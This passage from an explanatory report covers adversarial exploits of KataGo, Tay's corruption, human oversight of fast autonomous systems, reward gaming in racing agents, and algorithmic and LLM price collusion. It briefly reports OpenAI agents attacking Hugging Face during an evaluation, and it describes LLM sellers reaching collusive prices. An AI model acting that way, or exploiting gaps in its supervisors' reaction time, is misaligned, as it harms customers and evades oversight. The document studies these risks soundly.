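Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later KataGo networks and two further defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts directly. The table shows how often an adversary trained or retrained against each network won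 by capturing rings.

| Network under attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
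| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

These rates don't form a trend, because each network faced a different adversary with a different amount of training. More search usually helps the defender. Against the December 2023 network, for example, the adversary's win rate fell to 27% at 65,536 visits, according to *Beyond the Board*, an account of the work by the research institute FAR.AI. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in that network. An adversary exploited it to win 91% of games at 512 visits by inducing KataGo to give away two stones.

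The transformer's failure suggests that the convolutional design was not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is, because a program that only plays opponents of equal strength may never have to learn to judge these rings correctly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2024 paper that combines the two designs, reports better recognition of ring positions from 24 recorded games, but Tseng's group notes that the hybrid is still vulnerable.

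Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. But a small change to the attack made it work again, although a person who understood one version could easily defend against the others.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He had studied the program for months, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). In the second game he correctly followed a known sequence of more than 50 moves, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* remarks that KataGo chose this opening without taking its opponent into account. Neither newspaper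 describes a ring attack, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently even with the two stones. His win is better evidence that it helps to prepare for a fixed opponent than that KataGo has a flaw that guarantees victory.

In August Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who once lost to DeepMind's AlphaGo, claimed in a livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving the programs a nine-stone handicap. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes him describing chaotic moves that the program follows passively until it collapses. This sounds like the attacks of 2022, but his remark is not a test of a current network. The newest network in Tseng's experiments dates from May 2024, so the win rates in those experiments may not hold for the KataGo of 2026.

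### Microsoft's Tay

The chatbot Tay is a well-known example of users corrupting a system meant to learn from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter and other services in March 2016, and users soon got it to post racist and other abusive messages. Microsoft suspended Tay's Twitter account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets, according to the AI Incident Database.

How much Tay learned from these users is unclear. The Future of Life Institute (2016) says Tay analysed the language of tweets it received and incorporated that language into its own. But CNNMoney (2016) reports that users could make Tay repeat anything by telling it to "repeat after me". Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a specific vulnerability but, as The Next Web (2016) notes, didn't say what the vulnerability was. Some of the worst messages may therefore have been echoes, which a chatbot with the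 same command would have produced without learning from users.

Tay illustrates a risk of sharing what a system learns across users. CNNMoney describes it as essentially one central program that anyone could talk to. If such a program updates itself from every conversation, a few hostile users can change how it responds to everyone else. If a system instead keeps a separate memory for each person and clears it after the session, a false lesson affects only the person who taught it.

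### When learning protects a system

Whether adapting makes a system more vulnerable depends on how good its fixed policy would be. In matching pennies, a player who flips a fair coin can't be exploited, so adapting could only make that player more vulnerable. A matcher that always shows heads would be much safer if it adapted using multiplicative weights. Go is too complex for anyone to compute an equilibrium strategy, so every fixed Go program probably has weaknesses that some opponent could find.

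Attackers can also practise in private on an exact copy of a frozen program, then use the same trick in every match until the developers replace the network. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while attackers are still looking for a weakness. This might help over a series of games, because attackers would have to keep finding new versions of their trick. It would probably do little within a single game of Go, since KataGo's forecasts showed almost nothing wrong until the ring was about to be captured.

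Such a defence would also let attackers influence what the program learns. They could lose unimportant games to teach it a habit, then exploit it when more was at stake, as in the fifty-chip example. Adapting is therefore most dangerous when opponents can choose which rounds matter, know roughly how the system learns, and can teach it without losing much. Designers can reduce the danger with random choice, learning rules that limit swap regret, and budgets or detectors that return the system to a safe strategy when its opponent's play changes.

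## Can people supervise decisions made faster than they can follow?

A supervisor who noticed an opponent losing small rounds on purpose could stop the counting matcher before the fifty-chip round. But if the match ran at ten rounds a second, all 11 rounds would be over in 1.1 seconds, too soon for a person who needs two seconds to notice and respond. How much a supervisor can do in such a match depends mostly on what people decided before it began.

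### Approving, watching and setting limits

The strictest form of supervision is to approve every action before it happens. If a supervisor needs two seconds to consider each move of a matcher that could play every 0.1 seconds, the matcher plays at a twentieth of its speed and the supervisor makes 1,800 decisions an hour, probably with less and less thought. In matching pennies this only slows the game, because the opponent has to wait too, but a table tennis robot like Ace would miss the ball while waiting for approval.

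A supervisor can instead let the system act and step in when something looks wrong. The number of actions the system takes before the supervisor responds is the response time divided by the time between actions, which here is 2/0.1, or 20. A supervisor who halved their response time through practice would still be ten actions late.

People can also set limits before play begins. If a supervisor takes 20 rounds to stop the matcher, it can lose at most 20 chips with a limit of one chip a round, or 1,000 with a limit of 50. A slow supervisor may therefore be good enough if the limits are tight or if somebody can reverse the damage afterwards. But if a single action can do irreversible harm, even a quick supervisor may be too slow.

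Acting quickly and adapting quickly cause different problems. The matcher that moved its estimate 5% of the way towards each new result took about 14 rounds to change sides after its opponent's habits changed. At ten rounds a second, that takes about 1.4 seconds, so the matcher can reverse its strategy before the supervisor responds to the first sign of a change. At one round every five seconds, the same learning rule takes about 70 seconds, so the supervisor has time to look at the estimate and decide whether to let the matcher continue. A fixed matcher that plays ten rounds a second also acts faster than its supervisor can follow, but the supervisor can study its rule beforehand and know that the rule will still apply mid-match.

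### How quickly people take over from automation

Much of the experimental evidence on response times comes from automated driving, where a driver may have to take back the wheel when the car meets something it can't handle. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, almost all of them in driving simulators. The average time across them was 2.72 seconds, according to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), but individual averages ran from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. A system that acts every 0.1 seconds would take about 27 actions in the average time and nearly 200 in the longest.

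The range is so wide partly because the experiments involved different tasks. De Winter and colleagues told people to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds on average. Politis and colleagues gave drivers a 60-second countdown, and the drivers took almost 20 seconds. People tend to use some of the time they are given, so the second figure doesn't show how fast they could have been. Zhang's group found that drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the car alerted them with sound or vibration, and when they had already been through another take-over in the same experiment. They were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and age made no consistent difference.

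Figures from real cars are lower. Favarò and colleagues collected 1,143 take-overs reported by four manufacturers, and the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data, and warn manufacturers not to assume that simulator results apply on the road.

People who respond quickly don't necessarily respond well. In a review by Eriksson and Stanton, drivers who had three seconds to take over did so in 1.14 seconds on average, and those who had seven took 3.04. But drivers under severe time pressure tend to overreact, and Liang and colleagues cite studies in which more time led to steadier driving and fewer accidents, up to a point. Radlmayr and Bengler concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds, while Walch and colleagues thought ten seconds was enough. Liang and colleagues suggest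 judging a system by its *takeover buffer*, the time available minus the time the person needs, which is negative when the driver takes over too late.

An average also doesn't show how slow the slowest responses are. Suppose supervisors take two seconds on average, with a standard deviation of one second, and their times follow a typical skewed (lognormal) distribution. About 4% of interventions then take more than four seconds, and 1% take more than 5.4 seconds, by which time our system has performed more than 50 actions. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, make this point about their own data, noting that collisions are outliers among take-over times. They add that the participants knew they were in an experiment and that the analysis measured how quickly people took over, not how well.

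Alarms help people take control from automated systems sooner. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, linked alerts to take-over times about 65% shorter. But even a good alarm may go off too often for someone supervising a fast game player. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless rounds, at ten rounds a second it produces a false alarm about every ten seconds. Liang and colleagues cite a warning that drivers may treat take-over requests that come too early as false alarms and ignore them.

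An alarm also has to detect trouble, and one based on KataGo's own forecasts would not have sounded until its ring of stones was nearly captured. Most drivers can tell when a car is leaving its lane, but the supervisor of a superhuman player often can't tell a mistake from a strong move that looks odd. People would therefore probably do worse at supervising a player like KataGo than the driving figures suggest, unless they are specialists who expect something to go wrong.

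### AI pilots in simulators and in the air

Test pilots are specialists of this sort, and the US military has had them supervise AI pilots. The work began in simulators. At the end of the AlphaDogfight Trials in August 2020, an AI agent built by the contractor Heron Systems beat a human F-16 pilot in five straight simulated dogfights, according to DARPA (2020), the Pentagon research agency that ran the contest. Air Force Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Easily Beats Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Trial* reports that the pilot, call sign "Banger", had more than 2,000 hours in the F-16 and that the five fights started from different set-ups.

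An evenly matched agent would win all five fights only about 3% of the time, so the agent was probably the better player of this simulated game. Sandboxx's *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* attributes the agent's first four wins, all quick, to extremely precise aiming. The Next Web (2020) reports that Heron had trained it by deep reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind many of the game programs in earlier sections. Neither account suggests that it learned anything about Banger during the contest. Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the trials, says they were meant to build trust in autonomous systems. But a one-sided win over a pilot is little evidence of whether a pilot could supervise the same agent.

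The next stage tested supervision more directly. In December 2022, developers loaded their agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16 test aircraft, and the agents flew it over several days (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, when the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot (DefenseScoop, 2024). The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to attacks, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the flights took place.

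Two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout the dogfights. They monitored its systems and switched between agents to compare them, but never had to take over the flying, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). They also had an on/off switch for the AI. AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight* describes passes at 1,200 miles an hour with the aircraft less than half a mile apart. Two aircraft approaching head-on at that combined speed would cover half a mile in 1.5 seconds. A safety pilot who needed two seconds to take over would be half a second too late, and one who needed only one second would leave half a second for the aircraft to turn.

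The switch can't have been the only protection, then. The human pilot of the other F-16 wanted to avoid a collision, which an enemy might not, and the X-62A also has what its operators call a safety trip system. In engineering, a trip automatically disconnects something when a measurement leaves its permitted range, so it doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory calls the system's design key to testing quickly, because the team can change an agent and fly it again without running into safety problems.

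The same official says that engineers train the agents in simulation, fly them to find where the simulator differs from reality, update them with the flight data, and can fly the new versions within hours. Like Libratus's overnight repairs, this is retraining between flights rather than adaptation within a match. The programme also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. An agent might still have used its memory to adapt to the other pilot during a dogfight, but the learning the laboratory describes happened on the ground, where people had hours to check each change.

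In May 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, flew in the X-62A while its agents responded in real time to a simulated threat. FlightGlobal reports that neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, and that a safety pilot is always on board when the aircraft flies autonomously. Responding in real time shows that an agent is fast, but it doesn't show that the agent is adapting, because an agent with a frozen policy must also respond in real time.

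These flights are limited evidence of safety. Even if one flight in ten needed an intervention, a run of 21 without any would happen about 11% of the time, and the software kept changing, so these weren't 21 tests of the same system. Officials declined to tell Defense News how often the X-62A beat the other F-16. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme at DARPA, said its purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely. The programme did this by combining fast automatic protection, pilots keeping watch and slow changes to the software.

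### The crash of 6 May 2010

Financial markets have long used automated decision-makers, and no single person supervises all of them. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of two US regulators, the CFTC and SEC, traces the plunge to a large sale in an already nervous market.

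At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which rise and fall with the S&P 500 share index, for about $4.1 billion. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Many of the first buyers were probably high-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and sell very quickly and avoid holding much for long. By 2:41 they were selling some of what they had bought. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in about four minutes, which raised the volume and so made the fund's program sell faster. The price fell by about 3%.

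With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Under the 9% rule, that extra volume required about 2,430 more sales, though the trading had absorbed almost none of the contracts already on sale. The price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

Then the exchange's own safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. The price had just fallen 12.75 points in about half a second, according to CME Group, which runs the exchange. A supervisor who needed two seconds to react would have been about 1.5 seconds late. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and when trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Five seconds gives a person little time to reconsider, so programs may well have placed many of those new orders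 too.

The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by then. It kept selling until about 2:51 while prices rose, so its rule alone can't explain the crash. The crash resulted from that rule combined with a shortage of buyers and the reactions of other programs. Still, the choice of rule made the danger much greater. When the same company had made a similar sale earlier, partly by hand and with programs that considered price and time, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. This time the sale took 20 minutes. According to a New York Times summary quoted in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010), Barclays supplied the program but the fund company chose its settings. People had set a limit in advance, and the program appears to have followed it, but the limit was the wrong one because it ignored price and time.

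Pauses also did harm that afternoon. In the market for individual shares, many firms' programs stopped automatically when prices moved too far, so that people could decide whether it was safe to go on. They had to work out whether the price data were wrong, whether the exchanges would cancel trades, and whether there had been a disaster they hadn't heard about. Some traded by hand but could follow only a few shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold, and others withdrew from the market. Each firm had a sensible reason to stop, but with so many of them gone, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchange's pause, by contrast, applied to everyone trading E-minis at once. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, a remedy that isn't available after a mid-air collision.

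As a group, the fastest traders don't seem to have adapted their behaviour when prices collapsed on 6 May. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues compared second-by-second trading in E-minis that day with trading on the three days before. The relationship between price changes and what high-frequency traders bought or sold stayed the same during the collapse, although it changed for the slower market makers, who also buy and sell throughout the day. The study puts accounts into groups and could miss a single program that learned, but it gives no support to the idea that learning caused the crash. Fixed rules that reacted to one another within seconds were apparently enough to cause it.

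The high-frequency traders also stayed within their usual limit of three to four thousand contracts, building up a combined net holding of about 3,300. A limit on holdings protects the firm that sets it from a large loss, but the crash shows that it doesn't stop the firm's trading from affecting everybody else.

### Trading programs that learn to exploit others

A program that learns could make this kind of feedback more dangerous. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Financial Policy Committee warned that future autonomous trading models might find and exploit weaknesses in other firms' strategies in ways that set off or amplify price movements. A model might learn that it earns more when markets are under stress, and act to make stress more likely. The committee added that models might learn to collude or manipulate the market without their managers intending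 or knowing it.

The fund's 9% rule shows how this could work. Suppose a learning program finds by trial and error that after it trades heavily, somebody else sells more and the price falls. If it bets on a fall and then quickly buys and resells 10,000 contracts, it adds 20,000 to the trading volume, and the fund's program will try to sell another 1,800. The learning program needs no information about the rule, and a supervisor who checked its orders one at a time would see ordinary buying and selling. Here the adaptive program exploits one with a fixed rule, which is the opposite of the danger in the fifty-chip example.

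The bank was describing a possible future. It reported that autonomous AI trading models didn't yet appear to be in widespread use, though firms were experimenting with them. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms, 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making but only 2% were fully autonomous. Trading firms and hedge funds that used neural networks mostly did so within rule-based systems and with a "human in the loop". The bank defines that phrase only as building AI systems with human input. That need not mean anyone approves each trade, which would be impossible at 2,000 contracts a second.

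The firms had commercial reasons for caution too. Neural networks can behave unexpectedly in market conditions unlike those in their training data, and a firm's risk managers may not understand why a model has taken a position that could lose a lot of money. About half the firms in the survey said they only partly understood the AI they used.

This may be changing. *BoE flags AI risks in trading as adoption accelerates* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that the Bank of England and its regulatory arm have warned that firms are now using AI to trade and to assess credit risk. In July 2026 the bank called AI a growing threat to financial stability, partly because investors were betting so heavily on the technology (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing risks to financial stability from AI*). Wider use makes the 2025 scenario less remote, but neither warning is evidence that a trading program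 has learned to cause a crash.

### Supervising fast systems by limiting them in advance

Flight computers in a modern fighter adjust its control surfaces many times a second without the pilot's approval. Engineers decide beforehand how sharply the computers may let the aircraft turn, and test those limits. The pilot makes the slower decisions about where to fly and what to do there. Hardly anyone would say that such an aircraft is out of control because its computers are too fast to follow. By the same reasoning, a person doesn't need to follow every move of a game program if its limits rule out harmful moves and the person can still stop the match.

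This argument is sound for a system without an opponent, but an opponent can make a rare failure common. Suppose a limit fails in one situation out of 10,000. If situations arise at random, the system has about a 10% chance of meeting such a situation over 1,000 decisions. An opponent can search for that situation and, once it has found it, bring it about in every match, as the attackers did with KataGo's rings of stones. Engineers therefore need to test limits against people or programs that are trying to get around them, as well as in typical conditions.

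This applies to frozen policies too, but if the system adapts, its opponent also influences which policy the limits have to constrain. Engineers can test a fixed flight-control rule knowing that the aircraft will use the same rule. By round 500, an adaptive player may be using a policy that nobody has tested and that its opponent has deliberately taught it. Limits that hold for any policy, such as a maximum stake, still work, but those that engineers chose because the system behaved well in tests may not.

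The X-62A team avoided much of this problem by letting the agents act quickly but changing them only between flights. A game designer could do the same by freezing the policy during each match, clearing its memory afterwards, and having engineers test every update before the next match. However, an opponent who finds a weakness can keep exploiting it until the next update.

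## Do systems that play to win keep to the conduct their designers meant?

Testing every update before a match helps only if engineers know what conduct to test for. Designers usually train a game-playing system on a score, such as points or places gained, which leaves out much of what they want from the system.

Suppose a racing agent earns a point for each car it passes. A clean pass succeeds 40% of the time, and a pass that begins with a nudge to the other car's bumper succeeds 60% of the time. Reinforcement learning makes an action more common if higher scores tend to follow it, so the agent will learn to nudge without being told to and without needing any concept of cheating. The designers wanted skilful overtaking, but the score they chose rewards nudging more than clean passing.

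Competition widens this gap. An agent driving alone against the clock may cut corners on the track, and one racing against opponents may also nudge their cars. Every opponent adds tactics that the designers would have to anticipate, and some of these work only because of a weakness nobody knew about, like the rings of stones that beat KataGo. An agent that keeps learning during a match may also find such a tactic after the engineers have finished testing.

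Language models have also broken the rules of contests they were told to win. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident concerns how a system pursues a goal more than how it adapts to an opponent.

### Turning racing etiquette into a score

Sony faced this problem when it built GT Sophy, an agent that races in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) explain in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* that human stewards penalise drivers for unacceptable contact, but the rules are ambiguous and the stewards consider a lot of context. The game data available to the agent showed only that two cars had touched, not whether anybody deserved a penalty.

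The agent earned points for progress along the track and lost them for leaving it or hitting a wall. These rewards made it fast, but behind a fast opponent it would learn to follow rather than try to pass, because following earned plenty of progress without risking a crash. The researchers added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing it. Without the penalty, the agent could have earned points endlessly by dropping back ten metres and catching up again.

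Collisions were harder to score. The researchers tried several formulas that scored each collision by its circumstances, but stewards and test drivers found the agents trained on closer models of blame "much too aggressive". This is probably because an agent can learn from such a formula which collisions go unpenalised. For the final races, the researchers penalised every collision the agent was involved in, whoever caused it, and added extra penalties for the worst kinds.

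A heavier penalty can make an agent too cautious to overtake. Suppose a pass earns 1 point and carries a probability c of a collision that loses the agent P points. Attempting the pass earns 1 − cP on average, so the agent should attempt it only if c is below 1/P. With P at 5, it accepts a collision risk of up to 20%, and with P at 50, only 2%. If even a careful pass carries a 3% risk, the agent with the heavier penalty never overtakes. On the Circuit de la Sarthe, the high-speed track used for the Le Mans race, raising the general penalty made GT Sophy very timid. The researchers instead added a narrower penalty for collisions that looked unsporting, such as sideswiping a car on a straight.

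The agent's conduct also depended on its practice opponents. People may brake a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and an agent that had raced only copies of itself would run into the back of them. In racing, unlike chess or Go, one player's mistake can earn the other a penalty. The researchers therefore added older agents and the game's own slower drivers to the practice opponents. A version trained against only the game's drivers became too aggressive, while one trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

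In July 2021, GT Sophy beat three leading players' lap times, but four copies lost a team contest to four human drivers by 86 points to 70. The researchers then enlarged the network, improved the training and the mix of practice opponents, and made small changes to the rewards. In October the agent won the rematch by 104 to 52. Because so much changed at once, the two results don't show how much the reward changes contributed. Clearer evidence on conduct comes from a separate test, in which removing parts of the collision penalty made the agent notably more aggressive. Test drivers and stewards judged those versions much too unsportsmanlike.

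The version that won still received two penalties for excessive contact in the October race at Sarthe, while the human drivers received one penalty and two warnings. There were too few incidents to say who drove more cleanly. The researchers didn't choose this version by score alone. A committee reviewed the best candidates' results and videos, and test drivers raced against the finalists and gave their opinions.

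GT Sophy doesn't adapt during a race. Its network receives the current positions and movements of nearby cars, but no record of how an opponent drove earlier in the race. An agent can therefore misbehave without adapting, though adaptation could have made matters worse. GT Sophy could see cars behind it as clearly as those in front, whereas human drivers had to check their mirrors. It had practised only against opponents without blind spots, so it didn't deliberately exploit those of human drivers. If it had kept learning while racing people, it might have discovered them.

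### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A program that sets a shop's prices also competes with opponents, and its score is usually profit. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing on high prices, but they can keep prices high without an agreement.

Suppose two sellers each choose a high or a low price every week. They earn 10 each if both prices are high and 6 each if both are low. If only one price is low, the seller charging it earns 13 and the other earns 3. In a single week, a seller earns more with the low price whatever the other does. But suppose that after any price cut, both sellers charge the low price for a week before returning to the high one. A seller who cuts its price then earns 13 in the first week and 6 in the second, a total of 19, compared with 20 for keeping the price high. Undercutting is no longer worthwhile, even though the sellers have never communicated.

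Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) tested in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* whether programs would find such an arrangement by themselves. Each program used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much long-run profit to expect from each price in each situation. The programs could choose from 15 prices, and a situation consisted of the two prices from the previous period, which gives 225 situations and 3,375 table entries. After each period, a program updated the entry for the price it had just charged:

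new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, a′)].

Here s is the situation, a is the price, π is the profit just earned, and the last term is the table's estimate of the best long-run profit from the next situation, s′. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves, and δ, which was 0.95 in the main experiment, sets how much future profit counts. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value in their tables. The researchers neither told the programs to collude nor let them communicate.

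The researchers measured profit on a scale where 0% is the profit from ordinary competition and 100% is what a single monopolist would earn. With two sellers, the programs reached 70% to 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. The table gives averages for one typical combination of these settings.

| Market | Profit gain |
|---|---|
| Two sellers | 85% |
| Three sellers | 64% |
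| Four sellers | 56% |
| Two sellers, demand varies at random | 70–80% |
| Two sellers, 100 possible prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One seller enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Two sellers, each newly paired with an unfamiliar rival | About 20% at first |

In this market, each item costs 1 to supply and the competitive price is about 1.47. When both programs settled on the same price, that price was most often 1.78, about 21% above the competitive level.

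High prices alone don't prove collusion. A program may also charge too much because it has learned badly. Calvano and colleagues cite an earlier study in which programs kept prices high even though they had no memory and so couldn't punish a rival. To check for punishment in their own experiment, they forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When the price had been 1.78, the other program cut its own to about 1.54 in response. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. Cutting the price was unprofitable more than 95% of the time. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, profits fell close to the competitive level, so the high profits depended on the ability to respond to a rival.

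These programs adapt within a match by changing their tables as they play. They also adapt to a particular opponent. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, most of the extra profit disappeared, then quickly began to return. The new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original learning took.

### Would this happen in a real market?

The original programs learned very slowly. With a typical choice of settings, they took about 850,000 periods on average to settle, or about eight years if they change prices every five minutes. *Artificial Collusion* objects that Q-learning takes too long to find collusive strategies for them to matter to a firm's objective, and that it finds them only against competitors committed to the same algorithm. In Calvano's own settings, δ is 0.95, so a profit 100 periods away counts for only 0.6% as much as the same profit today,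 and a firm with that objective has no reason to wait hundreds of thousands of periods.

Calvano and colleagues respond to the concern about time by saying that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their programs in advance. The experiment with new rivals somewhat supports the second point, since retraining was much faster. They also accept that their market is highly simplified. For example, a real seller may cut its price because its costs have fallen, and a rival may be unable to tell this from an attempt to undercut it.

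There is evidence from real sellers in Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) report in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that profit margins rose after stations adopted it, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. This makes it less likely that margins rose simply because the software predicted demand better, since that should have helped stations without competitors too.

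Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the study's authors, give the size of the effect in a shorter article, also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Adoption raised margins by about 15% overall. In small markets where every station adopted, margins rose by almost 40% compared with those where none did. The percentage rise in prices was much smaller, because the margin is only part of the price. If a station earns 10 cents on a litre that sells for €1.50, a 40% higher margin adds 4 cents, or less than 3% of the price.

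The researchers couldn't see which stations used the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in four measures: how often a station changed its prices, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to oil prices and to the weather. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these measures shifted within four weeks. Because stations with rising margins might have been more likely to buy the software, the researchers used adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. In an earlier working paper, Assad's group put the increases at 9% for stations with competitors and 28% where both stations in a two-station market adopted, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

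When all the stations in a market had adopted the software, they became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in Calvano's simulations. A fixed rule to match any cut could also explain it, since the study doesn't show what the programs had learned or whether competing stations used the same one. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms.

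### Language models as sellers

Language models avoid the problem of training time, because their developers have already trained them on other material. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, placed them in a market like the one Calvano's group had used. They plainly instructed each model to maximise long-term profit, and after each period they showed it both sellers' prices and its own sales. They didn't mention collusion or price wars, or tell the model that its competitor was also a computer. Pairs of models quickly reached prices above the competitive level. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers report that this still happened with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than those available when they began.

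Small changes to the instructions had a large effect on prices. One version repeated that the model should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices, with profits close to a monopolist's. A manager who wrote the first version might never have thought about collusion.

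The researchers also tested whether the models' written reasoning affected the prices they set. When they returned to an earlier point in a run and replaced a model's reasoning with text from another run about avoiding a price war, the model charged substantially more. In Payne's crisis games, by contrast, models often described a situation well without acting on the description. The models' prices were also consistent with rewarding a rival for high prices and punishing it for low ones over several periods.

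But these markets are simulated, and the finding may not apply to every kind of competition. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports a related result in a different setting, where models chose how much of several products to sell and divided the market between them. Fish and colleagues note that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI for pricing, but this doesn't show that the airlines' tools collude.

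Researchers also define "collusion" differently. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the broad definition used by Fish's group, which covers any outcome above the competitive level that algorithms reach without being designed to collude. Calvano's group also requires a system of rewards and punishments. The stricter definition matters for predicting whether high prices will last. A competitor can profit by undercutting a program that charges too much by mistake, but undercutting one that punishes price cuts may not be profitable.

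Sony wanted clean races, so it lost something when GT Sophy drove badly. But a firm that asks pricing software for profit may be quite satisfied if the software delivers it through high prices, at its customers' expense. The firm also has only a limited legal reason to object, because in most countries, according to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own breaks no competition law. Enforcement may become stricter, however. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, quoted by Fish and colleagues, has warned firms that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

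### What a penalty can and can't do

A regulator could try to penalise collusive pricing as Sony penalised collisions, but would first have to define it. The competitive price in a real market is hard to know because it depends on constantly changing costs and demand. The regulator could instead penalise the behaviour that keeps prices high. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could run a pricing program in simulated markets and flag it if it responds to a competitor's price cut with a punishment meant to keep prices high. But ordinary competitors match price cuts too, and a rule that discouraged matching could leave customers paying more.

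A penalty also discourages bad conduct without ruling it out. In the racing example, if the penalty for a collision is 5 points but the last pass of a championship is worth 10, the agent gains 5 points even when a collision is certain, so it will attempt the pass every time. A shield, which blocks forbidden actions, would avoid this particular problem. To set a large enough penalty, designers have to know the most the agent could gain by misbehaving, and an opponent or a change in the stakes can raise that amount.

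### Keeping play close to human play

Designers can avoid listing every kind of bad conduct by rewarding a system for playing as people do. Researchers developed a method called piKL for this purpose and tested it in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe, in a version that doesn't let them talk to each other. They first train a network on records of human games to predict how often people choose each move in a given position. This network's predictions are the *anchor policy*, written τ. According to *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), each player's policy π then aims to maximise

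expected reward − λ × D(π, τ).

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π is from τ. It equals the sum over all moves a of π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)], which is zero if the two policies are identical. The number λ sets how much the program has to gain to justify departing from human play. If Q(a) is the expected reward from move a, the best policy chooses each move with probability proportional to

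τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ).

Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth one point more. With λ at 10, the program chooses B 11% of the time, almost the same as people do. With λ at 1, it chooses B 23% of the time, and with λ at 0.1, almost always. In Diplomacy, a move's value also depends on what the other players do. *DipLLM* (2025), which applies a language model to the game, explains that the program therefore repeatedly recalculates each player's policy from the others' latest policies, until the policies approach an equilibrium.

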